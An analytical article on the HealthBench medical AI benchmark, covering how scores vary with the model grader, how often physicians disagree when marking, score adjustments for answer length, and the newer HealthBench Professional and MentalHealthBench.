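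Settings could also have affected the scores. The maintainers gave Claude a budget of 16,000 tokens for reasoning, to match the extended thinking in OpenAI's paper, but the original budget may have been different. This can't explain why o1, which ran on its default settings, more than doubled its score. The maintainers had to use a later version of Gemini because Google had withdrawn the one from March 2025.

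Two other results suggest that the grader probably caused much of the change. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose by 0.06 on all 5,000 conversations, so the choice of sample can't explain that gain. Flathers and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 Hard conversations with OpenAI's original grader and grading settings, and got 0.157 against a published 0.16. An outside team can therefore reproduce a Hard score almost exactly when it uses the same grader.

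The direction of the changes is informative too. Gpt-4o-mini isn't simply more lenient, because the highest scores fell while the lowest rose. On HealthBench Consensus, where models normally do very well, the reruns gave error rates of 0.194 to 0.218, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 in OpenAI's paper. A grader that makes more mistakes in both directions would produce this pattern:

share marked "met" = (share truly met × share of those passed) + (share truly unmet × share of those wrongly passed)

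Suppose a grader gets 15% of verdicts wrong, both when a criterion is met and when it isn't. A model that truly meets 90% of the criteria would appear to meet 78%, and one that truly meets 10% would appear to meet 22%. The gap between them would shrink from 80 points to 56. Missed penalties would raise the scores of bad answers further.

The Hard subset may be especially sensitive to this. If OpenAI chose its conversations partly because models had scored badly on them when GPT-4.1 was the grader, some would be there because GPT-4.1 had marked the answers too harshly. Another grader wouldn't repeat the same mistakes, so scores would rise even if it was no more lenient overall.

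The maintainers had earlier tried gpt-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 as graders on OpenAI's meta-evaluation. They found no statistically significant difference between the three, so they kept gpt-4o-mini even though it was outdated. But graders that look equally good on the meta-evaluation can still produce different benchmark scores. The check used only the consensus criteria, while most of the points in the full benchmark depend on other criteria. It also left out GPT-4.1, so it couldn't show whether gpt-4o-mini would reproduce the published scores.

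Other teams have changed the grader while keeping the answers fixed, which removes the problems with samples and settings. In most cases the broad conclusions survived:

- *Health-SCORE* compared marks from GPT-4.1 and o3 on the same answers from GPT-5, and reached the same conclusions on all five axes.
- *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models, used three open models as graders. The paper's own models stayed in the same order, but scores were always highest with CompassJudger-2-32B and lowest with GPT-OSS-120B.
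- *Judging the Judges* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and then GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, mark seven models on 3,931 English conversations. All seven scored lower under GLM, by between 0.7 and 5.1 points out of 100.

The biggest drop in *Judging the Judges* was for a model trained with GPT-4o as the grader. It scored 2.6 points higher than a model trained with a Qwen grader when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, but half a point lower when GLM did. One plausible explanation is that it had learned to write in ways that OpenAI's graders reward. Rankings are therefore less stable when some of the models were trained on verdicts from a model related to the grader.

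In September 2026, *When Rubrics Fail*, a paper on planted errors, reported that its researchers still knew of no systematic study of how HealthBench scores vary with the grader. They therefore had three strong models from different companies mark the same answers.

### Three graders on the same mental-health answers

The most detailed comparison of graders comes from HealthBench-Psych, the mental-health subset of HealthBench by Flathers and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 screened all 5,000 conversations, and three clinicians then reviewed the candidates. The clinicians also reviewed 150 rejected conversations, mixed in without labels, and judged that 9 of them (6%) belonged in the subset. The team had set a limit of 5%, so it searched the rejected conversations again before settling on the final 610.

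GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded 20 models, and the Kendall's tau between any two of the resulting rankings was 0.926 to 0.947. Two rankings therefore differed on the order of only 5 to 7 of the 190 pairs of models. Five models were effectively tied at the top, so even perfect grading might not have settled their order.

Gemini's leniency varied with the model it was marking. It scored Kimi K2.6, the top-scoring model, 0.095 higher than GPT-4.1 did (0.695 against 0.600). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lowest-scoring model, the difference was 0.148 (0.273 against 0.125). As in the reruns with gpt-4o-mini, changing the grader raised the weakest model's score most. Subtracting a fixed amount from Gemini's scores would therefore not reproduce GPT-4.1's.

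Comparing scores from different graders can reverse a result. Kimi K3 scored lower than its predecessor, K2.6, under all three graders. But K3's score from Gemini (0.652) is higher than K2.6's score from GPT-4.1 (0.600), so comparing those two scores would make K3 look like an improvement.

Flathers and colleagues also checked whether graders favour models from their own company. Gemini at first seemed to, scoring Google's models 0.122 higher than the other graders did, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku seemed to mark their own companies' models down. After the researchers corrected for each grader's overall strictness, the differences fell to less than 0.01 for all three. This is reassuring about using an OpenAI model to grade other OpenAI models, though the study covered one specialty and three graders, none of which used extended reasoning.

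The study also shows that a score of zero has no special meaning in HealthBench. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and the graders marked the empty replies like any others. One empty reply averaged −0.34 across the three graders, probably because the rubric contained penalties for leaving things out. Another averaged 0.15, perhaps because some criteria award points for avoiding a fault, which an empty reply does automatically, or because the graders made mistakes.

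### What physicians scored

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations, and GPT-4.1 marked them in the same way. Physicians who worked without AI averaged 0.13. Others who worked from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models (GPT-4o and o1-preview) averaged 0.31, and those who worked from answers by its April 2025 models (GPT-4.1 and o3) averaged 0.48. The April 2025 models' own answers averaged 0.49.

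The scale seems to measure something other than medical competence. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.16 in the same paper, and few people would prefer its medical advice to a physician's, although its average and the physicians' may cover different conversations. A headline saying that AI gives medical advice almost four times as well as doctors do could therefore mislead.

A large part of it is probably how much the answer includes. Completeness is the biggest of the five axes, and even the accuracy criteria mostly reward saying more. Google's summaries, which averaged 283 words, earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Agnoli and colleagues found that 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost were for missing content and 11% for stating something wrong.

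A physician's natural reply to a message is often a few sentences long. A doctor might tell the woman who was afraid of insulin needles that modern needles are very fine and that she should come in to discuss the dose. That is reasonable from someone who expects to see her soon, but it would earn only 10 of the 22 positive points in her example rubric, a score of 0.45. A chatbot that explains everything in one long message would score much higher.

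Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Among Google's summaries, longer ones scored only slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.14. And since physicians wrote the criteria, a low score means the answers left out things other physicians wanted to see. Some of these could be important, such as the symptoms that should send a patient to hospital. A study could separate the two explanations by asking physicians to write answers as long as the models', with enough time to do so, or by comparing physicians and models on only the safety criteria.

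The result for physicians who worked from the April 2025 answers is also ambiguous. It may mean that GPT-4.1 and o3 had already included nearly everything a physician would add. But physicians also improve a draft by cutting it, and the scoring formula gives little credit for that. Removing a correct but unnecessary paragraph can lose points for completeness, and gains none unless the rubric penalizes excess. An edited answer could therefore be better for the patient but score no higher than the original.

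The rise from 0.31 to 0.48 mainly reflects better drafts. It doesn't show that physicians became better at using AI in those seven months.

### Uneven coverage and outside assessments

An average over 5,000 conversations can also hide how little the benchmark tests some dangerous situations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 conversations about mental health. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them (about 89 conversations), suicidal crises 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders 1.5% (about 5) and psychosis 0.9% (about 3).

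Three conversations can't show whether a model handles psychosis safely. A model could encourage a user's delusions in all three and its overall HealthBench score would barely change. The mental-health average wouldn't reveal much either. In the RAND analysis, models' mental-health scores ranged from 0.034 below their overall scores to 0.047 above. Flathers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on their subset and 0.48 on the whole benchmark. The RAND analysis therefore recommends that developers report results for separate clinical areas and kinds of failure.

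Flathers and colleagues found 610 conversations about mental health in HealthBench, while the RAND team found 332. Flathers and colleagues included topics such as sleep problems, memory loss and ADHD, which may account for part of the difference. They found the same imbalance as the RAND team, with 112 conversations in their largest category, mental health around pregnancy and birth, and 19 about suicide and self-harm.

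*Mindbench.ai*, a paper about a platform for testing models in mental health care, notes that most of the clinicians who scored HealthBench's mental-health cases were not mental-health specialists, and questions whether the benchmark is reliable for this field. If the physicians who supplied the reference marks lacked the relevant expertise, a model grader could agree with them perfectly and still miss what a psychiatrist would notice.

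HealthBench's coverage is thin in other areas too. Liu and Liu found that 85% of the conversations are in English. Of the 674 diseases they identified in the benchmark, only 57 were rare, and these accounted for 4.7% of disease mentions. Postpartum depression came up more often than high blood pressure. They consider the mix well suited to testing chatbots for patients, because it resembles what people ask about more than what doctors treat. But most of the conversations are synthetic, and real patients change the subject, leave things out and have worries that nobody anticipated. Liu and Liu recommend adding anonymised transcripts of real consultations, as well as cases that continue over several visits.

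Experts who commented at the launch were mostly positive. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that marking answers against physician-written criteria is "a very good way to do such evaluations". He praised the benchmark's breadth and the decision to make it public, and said it complemented MedHELM, Stanford's benchmark, because it covers situations outside health systems. Ethan Goh, who runs a Stanford group that evaluates AI, was more measured. He said companies had been rushing out medical products without robust evaluation, and that HealthBench "does help fill the gap somewhat". Both commented on the design before outside teams had rerun the benchmark with other graders.

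*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, criticises HealthBench's criteria because physicians chose and weighted each one without explaining why it mattered more than another, and because nothing connects the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence behind them. GAPS instead generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which would make it easier to check where a criterion came from. But a guideline can't determine how many points an answer should get for calming a woman who is afraid of needles, compared with telling her to check her blood sugar before meals. Someone still has to decide that, and in HealthBench the people deciding were at least physicians.

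## How often physicians disagree over the same criterion

GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 looks acceptable mainly because physicians score no higher when compared with each other. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the verdicts from OpenAI's test of the grader to find out where the disagreement between physicians comes from. Physicians had split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, each of which was one answer in one conversation, checked against one criterion.

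All of these cases use the 34 consensus criteria. Physicians agreed that these criteria matter, but sometimes disagreed about whether a particular answer met them. They split on 25.8% of the emergency-referral cases. The rate was lowest for responding under uncertainty (19.2%) and highest for context seeking (30.0%). Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model on this part of HealthBench, nevertheless call the criteria "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters".

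Disagreement on this scale is common in medicine. An earlier study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas found 75.3% concordance between pathologists on breast biopsies, and only 48% on borderline ones. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which 15 clinicians rated 250 responses, most of them AI-generated, on four-point scales. Pairs of clinicians gave the same score only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. Merging the scores into broader categories raised agreement to 59.3% to 79.6%, a range that includes HealthBench's 77.5%.

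### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a "met" verdict counts as 1 and a "not met" verdict as 0. Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variance of these numbers into a part that goes with the physician, a part that goes with the criterion, and whatever is left over for the single case:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
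| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Single case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07, so a typical physician marks "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than average. The same calculation gives 17 points for criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven physicians whose marking was unusual, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

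The 81.8% includes real differences between answers as well as noise in physicians' judgement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. Even if physicians never disagreed, an answer that warned about side effects would get "met" and one that didn't would get "not met", and that difference would count towards the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas, however, treat the share as noise, a mix of physicians' individual reactions to particular cases and chance.

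The 22.5% split rate allows a rough correction to the 81.8% figure. If physicians mark a case "met" with probability p, two of them split with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of one verdict is p(1 − p), half the split probability. Half of 22.5% is 0.1125, or about 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. Differences in physicians' general strictness account for 2.4 points of this, which leaves about 60 points for disagreement over particular cases. The remaining 22 points or so of the 81.8% would be real differences between answers. Disagreement is therefore still the largest part of the variance, but its share is smaller than 81.8%.

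Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled whether physicians disagreed, and found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. So OpenAI could not eliminate most of the disagreements by fixing a small group of badly written criteria.

### What makes a split more likely

Medical specialty doesn't predict disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas had a model sort the conversations into 26 specialties, and none of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement rates. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases. They also didn't seem to agree more when marking within their own specialty, but this is a weak test because the data don't include physicians' specialties, and the researchers had to guess them from the conversations each physician had marked.

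Physicians disagreed more often over criteria that call for a value judgement, such as whether advice is "appropriate", than over factual ones. But this difference, together with the lengths of the criterion and the answer, explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. There were just 34 consensus criteria, few of them plainly factual, and about 70% of their requirements were value judgements. The small effect therefore seems to be weak evidence against the idea that judgement-heavy criteria are harder to mark, and we can't infer much from it about how well physicians would agree on precise criteria.

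Accounting for HealthBench's own labels for themes and kinds of quality didn't reduce the 81.8% either. A model given numerical representations of the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted when physicians would disagree no better than guessing.

Missing information was the clearest predictor of disagreement. In a separate exercise from the marking, physicians had labelled each conversation in part of HealthBench by its kind of uncertainty. Some conversations were ambiguously phrased or lacked details that the user could have supplied. In others, the only uncertainty was medical, and asking the user more questions would not have removed it.

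| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split verdicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the share of split cases divided by the share of unanimous ones. They are 0.39 with missing context and 0.15 with no uncertainty, which gives the ratio of 2.55. A split could arise if, for example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my heart tablets" without naming them, and the answer is to avoid ibuprofen with blood thinners. One physician may think this covers the danger, while another thinks the user should have been asked which tablets they were.

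Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. That probably understates the effect, since the table would have about 31% fewer splits if the 28.0% fell to 13.2%. This estimate assumes that the missing context causes the splits, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in the criteria that physicians applied.

The odds ratio of 1.01 for medical uncertainty probably covers only the theme on responding under uncertainty, because the split rate across the three groups averages 19.2%, the same as for that theme. The theme's criteria are presumably about how an answer handles uncertainty. Two physicians can agree that an answer states the evidence is unsettled, even if they would treat the patient differently.

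Physicians also split more often on middling answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" verdicts and found that disagreement followed an inverted U. Where more than 94% of verdicts were "met", physicians split on only 1.9% of cases. Where fewer than half were, they split on 38.5%. Physicians therefore agree on very good answers, but the second figure is weak evidence about very bad ones because it groups everything below half. Part of the pattern is also automatic, because the same verdicts define both quality and disagreement. The effect remained in a version of the test that left out the case in question, but it explained only 3.0% of the variation.

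### How often a perfect grader would agree with a physician

Disagreement among physicians limits how well any grader can do against their marks. Suppose that every case has a true verdict, and that each physician finds it with probability p, independently of the other. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two physicians agree 77.5% of the time, p is about 0.87, meaning each physician is right in about 87% of cases. A perfect grader would therefore agree with one physician in only about 87% of cases. The other 13% would look like the grader's mistakes, although they would all be the physician's.

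Imperfect graders also end up closer together than they should be. A grader that is right with probability g agrees with one physician at a rate of g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − p):

| Grader's true accuracy | Agreement with one physician |
|---|---|
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 87% | 77.5% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 100% | 87% |

The example assumes that both physicians are equally accurate, but this assumption has little effect on the result. If one were right 95% of the time, the other would have to be right about 81% of the time, and their average would still be 88%.

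The assumption that the physicians err independently matters more. A confident, well-written answer might mislead both in the same way, and their agreement would be mistaken for accuracy. If they made the same mistake on 5% of cases and otherwise erred independently, each would be right only 82% of the time.

The assumption that mistakes are equally likely on every case is probably the most wrong, since physicians disagree more often when context is missing or the answer is middling. At the extreme, physicians would never err on 55% of cases and would guess on the other 45%. They would still agree with each other 77.5% of the time, because half of their guesses would match by chance. But a perfect grader would also agree with one physician on only 77.5% of cases. So with independent errors, the ceiling could be anywhere from 77.5% to 87%.

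Some criteria may have no correct verdict. If physicians disagree about whether an answer "gives enough detail" only because they prefer different amounts of detail, no verdict is right, and a grader that scores higher is only closer to the preferences of the particular physicians who marked the answers.

The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench by Hisada and colleagues is only a weak test of the formula. Its physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, from which the formula predicts an accuracy of 86%. Against the reviewed standard, the two sets of physicians' marks had macro F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898, which should be close to raw accuracy here because about half the items were "met". These scores are near the prediction mostly because of how the standard was made. If the reviewers accepted every verdict on which a pair agreed, and sided with one physician on each split, the average accuracy would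 have to be 75.6% plus half of 24.4%, or 87.8%, which is exactly the average of the two scores. A standard built this way can't reveal mistakes that both physicians made.

### Two readings of "as good as physicians"

OpenAI's result could mean that GPT-4.1 has reached the limit of the task. Borgohain and Mariathas lean toward this view and attribute its score of 0.709 mainly to disagreement among physicians. They would be right in the toss-up version of the example, where even a perfect grader would agree with a physician only 77.5% of the time, about the same as GPT-4.1's estimated 79%.

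The other interpretation is that agreement with physicians is too imprecise a measure to tell good graders from mediocre ones. If mistakes are spread evenly over the cases, the same 79% agreement means that GPT-4.1 is right about 89% of the time, and a better grader could still gain eight points of agreement. Raw agreement is an especially weak measure here because a grader that marks everything "met" does almost as well as a second physician. Macro F1 gives that grader a low score, but it can't show whether an ordinary grader's remaining disagreements with physicians are the grader's own mistakes.

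Results from Hisada and colleagues give some support to the idea that a looser standard lowers graders' scores and narrows the differences between them. On 412 items that overlap with OpenAI's physician test, their English-language graders had macro F1 scores of 0.667 to 0.674 against the original physicians, below the physicians' 0.728 with each other. Model graders had higher and more widely spread scores, from 0.795 to 0.851, on the reviewed Japanese standard. The languages and criteria also differ, so the standard may not be the only cause.

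Whether the models or the physicians score higher also depends on the choice of standard. All nine Japanese grader set-ups scored above the 0.756 agreement between individual physicians, but none matched the 0.858 and 0.898 that physicians scored against the reviewed standard. Neither comparison is fair, because the first gives the models a cleaner standard to match and the second scores physicians against a standard built partly from their own marks.

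When two physicians split, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so a grader always gets half of the available agreement. To reach 79% overall, GPT-4.1 must have matched about 87% of the unanimous pairs and contradicted about one in eight. GPT-4.1 may have been wrong in those cases, or they may have been toss-ups on which the two physicians happened to agree. Marks from more physicians on each case would help to decide between these explanations, because two physicians agree on a toss-up half the time, but five do so only one time in 16. A grader that often contradicted five unanimous physicians would almost certainly be making mistakes, unless all five had misread the answer in the same way. HealthBench can't support this test on a large scale, because nearly all of its cases have exactly two physicians.

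Borgohain and Mariathas would prioritize having physicians grade the same case twice. No physician in the HealthBench data did so, which means the data can't distinguish lasting differences of opinion from judgments that the same physician would have changed on a second look. In a pathology study they cite, pathologists who reexamined borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, averaging more of them would produce a much better standard, but if each held to a different view, adding physicians would only measure the division more precisely.

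Having a separate panel discuss the splits would also help. Some would probably disappear once one physician pointed out a sentence that the other had missed. The splits that remained after discussion would be a better estimate of the limit of the task.

### Clinical guidelines or expert opinion

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that basing HealthBench's criteria on expert opinion risks making regional biases and individual clinicians' habits the standard. The problem is worse in low- and middle-income countries, because local guidelines may differ and HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases only sparsely.

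One proposal is to link criteria to version-controlled clinical guidelines, so that it's clear which edition each criterion came from. Scoring would account for the strength of the evidence using GRADE, a standard system for rating medical evidence, and would include rules for overriding a guideline when the context requires it. Mutisya (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, describes a guideline-driven benchmark of this kind as a model for other African health systems.

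Some faults that Hisada and colleagues found in HealthBench support the objection. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression asks how to feel less groggy on sertraline, an antidepressant. The rubric combined criteria from several physicians, and it gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine but deducted 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding. The Japanese physicians resolved the conflict by adding a limit of about 200 to 300 mg a day. Linking the criteria to guidelines might have exposed the contradiction earlier. It would also let maintainers see which criteria to revise when a guideline changes, as Japan's advice on high blood pressure did in 2025.

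The usual reply is that guidelines leave many questions open, and that expert opinion fills the gaps anyway. For example, *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that several AI studies use as a standard, provides expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal, according to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025). *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) also bases its grading on *BMJ Best Practice*, but acknowledges that this is a single editorial source that may differ from national guidelines. The paper also warns that grading against detailed guidelines may reward exhaustive, checklist-style answers.

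Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that neither guidelines nor expert opinion should be the final standard. They say both have fundamental limits as ground truth, partly because guidelines are fairly coarse and often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They would rely more on records of what happened to patients after treatment. This makes sense for a question such as which drug works better, but it's harder to see how such records could settle whether an answer should have included one more question.

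Clinicians don't reason perfectly, and physicians who split on more than a fifth of cases probably don't either, so guidelines might improve on their decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues from economics that guidelines can't do this if clinicians and guideline panels reason perfectly and both want the best for patients, because a guideline could then at most reproduce the clinicians' decisions.

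Better-sourced criteria may not reduce those splits much, though. If a criterion quoted a guideline's exact threshold for treating high blood pressure, physicians would probably agree on whether an answer had applied it to a reading of 150 over 95. But if the user had written only that her blood pressure was "a bit high", physicians could still disagree on whether the answer should have asked for the number first.

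## HealthBench Professional and MentalHealthBench

By 2026, OpenAI's newest models could barely improve their scores on the easiest part of HealthBench, its 34 consensus criteria. Five of them scored between 95.1 and 95.6 out of 100, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September. OpenAI believes that HealthBench as a whole is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, where marking errors hide the remaining differences between them.

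In April of that year, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians with their work. MentalHealthBench followed in September. Both still rely on expert-written criteria and a model grader, but OpenAI used newer graders, checked the mental-health criteria more strictly, and stopped giving full credit for long answers.

### Questions from clinicians

HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a system of cooperating AI agents tested on the benchmark, OpenAI selected the conversations from 15,079 that physicians from 50 countries and 26 specialties had produced. The tasks include advice on a patient's care, clinical documents and medical research. In 115 of the conversations, the clinician sends a second message that refines the question.

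About a third of the conversations come from physicians who were trying to make models fail. This makes the test harder, but a hospital can't use a score of 60 to tell how often a model will help its doctors on an ordinary day. These conversations also complicate comparisons between models and physicians, because nobody looked for questions that physicians get wrong.

The benchmark has about two criteria per conversation, some of which combine several requirements, while HealthBench has roughly ten. When a conversation has two equally weighted criteria, one wrong verdict changes the answer's score by 50 points out of 100. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over 525 conversations, but a grader that consistently misreads one kind of criterion would still distort the average.

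Repeating the test reduces the effect of random variation between runs. *InclusionMed* (2026), which introduces another medical benchmark, averaged 4,200 grades per model on HealthBench Professional, eight for each conversation. But repetition can't make up for the small number of conversations. If scores on single conversations had a standard deviation of 35 points, sampling 525 conversations would alone give each model's average a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Comparing two models on the same conversations removes some of that error, but a one-point lead probably means little.

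### The length adjustment

Because longer answers tend to score higher, OpenAI now reports scores that it has adjusted for length. To work out the adjustment, it ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them:

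adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

For HealthBench Professional the rate is 1.47 points, so an answer of 3,000 characters with a raw score of 60 falls to about 57. An answer of 1,000 characters with the same raw score rises to about 63. The rate is different for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | Points lost at 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
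| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

These rates are the best argument for adjusting scores for length, because they estimate how many points an OpenAI model can gain by writing longer answers. On HealthBench Hard, where GPT-6 Astra's raw score is only 34.2, going from 2,000 to 4,000 characters would add about 16 points. HealthBench Professional is about half as sensitive to length as the original HealthBench, possibly because an answer with two criteria to meet gains less from mentioning everything.

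The adjustment also changes which model scores best. On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra has a raw score of 56.9, below the 58.4 of GPT-5.5, an earlier model. But its answers are shorter, averaging 1,760 characters against 2,313, and after the adjustment it leads by 58.3 to 56.5. Whether OpenAI's models improved on this benchmark therefore depends on whether one accepts the adjustment.

Adjusting for length can also reverse the ranking of models from different companies. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the South Korean company NAVER, compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both without extended reasoning. Claude leads by 67.94 to 62.36 on raw scores but trails by 57.76 to 59.08 on adjusted ones. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the penalties imply average answers of about 5,460 characters for Claude and 3,120 for Sol.

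A doctor between two patients might well prefer the shorter answer. But OpenAI measured the effect of length only on its own models, and Claude's extra text could be more or less useful than theirs. The straight-line adjustment also can't separate useful additions from padding, because it subtracts the average gain from writing more, including any gain from telling the doctor something she needed to know. Fitting a separate line for each company's models, or asking clinicians to choose between long and short answers to the same question, might give a fairer rate.

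The formula gives odd results for very short answers. A blank reply with a raw score of 0 would get 5.9 on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, unless OpenAI makes an exception for it. This has little effect on models that answer nearly everything, but a model that often refuses would gain points for not answering.

InclusionMed's researchers applied the adjustment to each grade before averaging and clipped only the final mean. Because the adjustment is linear, adjusting the average gives the same result, so anyone who knows a model's raw score and average answer length can check the published figure. GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional average 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowers its score by 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7, as OpenAI reports.

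Other developers don't always lead with adjusted scores. NAVER's headline result for its own small model, KMed-31B, is an unadjusted 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, compared with an unadjusted 34.2 for GPT-6 Astra. If KMed's answers averaged about 3,900 characters, the adjustment would lower its score to 36.6, the same as Astra's adjusted score.

### Scores of physicians and models

For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI had physicians write answers with unlimited time and web access, and their answers scored 43.7. ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, scored 59.0, and GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects benchmark results.

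OpenAI's system cards from August and September give more recent results. The Instant models and the two marked "August" are versions for everyday use in ChatGPT.

| Model | Adjusted score | Raw score | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 | 33.8 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | 40.7 | 2,775 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 44.1 | 46.8 | 2,920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 |
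| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 54.0 | 56.6 | 2,894 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September card) | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |

The physicians' score of 43.7 is higher than that of GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free ChatGPT users until August, and about the same as that of GPT-5.6 Luna. Whether AI does better than doctors on this test therefore depends on the model. OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

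Physicians scored much higher on HealthBench Professional than on the original HealthBench, where they averaged 13 out of 100 without AI. One possible explanation for the low original score is that they wrote less than they could have, and HealthBench Professional addressed this by giving them unlimited time. But OpenAI also changed the tasks and the criteria, so it's hard to say how much the extra time helped.

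The remaining 15.3-point gap between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians may arise because the product includes important points that a physician working alone forgets. The product may also be better at writing in the style the grader rewards. Brevity can explain only part of the gap, because even an empty answer gains at most 5.9 points from the length adjustment. A panel of clinicians who compared the two sets of answers without knowing who wrote them could help separate the other two explanations.

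### MentalHealthBench and its criteria

MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations and 5,262 criteria. In OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the company argues that earlier tests in this area concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance. Most of the new conversations are less dramatic. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, a Spanish-language news report, gives the shares:

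| Severity | Share | Conversations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Not acute | 53.5% | 650 |
| High severity | 18.2% | 221 |
| Emergency | 28.3% | 344 |

The 344 emergencies are a large improvement on HealthBench, in which Flathers and colleagues found only 19 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The conversations involve adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. All of them are synthetic, which protects privacy but makes the test depend on how well OpenAI imitated how distressed people write. The topics also don't appear in the same proportions as in ChatGPT, so the average score doesn't estimate how well the chatbot responds to its users.

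More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria and a third adjudicated. OpenAI kept a criterion only if two experts supported it and the third did not contradict it. As in HealthBench, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The criteria include clinical accuracy, empathy, respect for a person's autonomy and appropriate urgency.

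This procedure addresses two problems with earlier rubrics. HealthBench combined criteria from different physicians, so one rubric both rewarded and penalised caffeine for a breastfeeding mother. Under the new rule, an expert who objected to the caffeine advice could have blocked it. The rule should also reduce the influence of any one writer, which was considerable in the study of clinical notes.

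But requiring agreement can also remove good criteria. Suppose one psychiatrist notices that a cheerful message about sleeping three hours a night could be an early sign of mania, and wants the answer to ask about it. If neither colleague agrees that this matters, the criterion is dropped, even if the psychiatrist was right. The requirement favours criteria that most experts would think of, but one specialist's knowledge is most valuable for spotting rare or subtle dangers.

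OpenAI reported 57.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is.

### Evidence that the graders are sound

For the original HealthBench, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading, which showed modest agreement. There is less evidence for the new graders. Wizwand lists GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, as the grader of the physicians' answers on HealthBench Professional. The health sections of OpenAI's August and September system cards report scores on that benchmark to a tenth of a point, but do not report how often the grader agrees with a physician.

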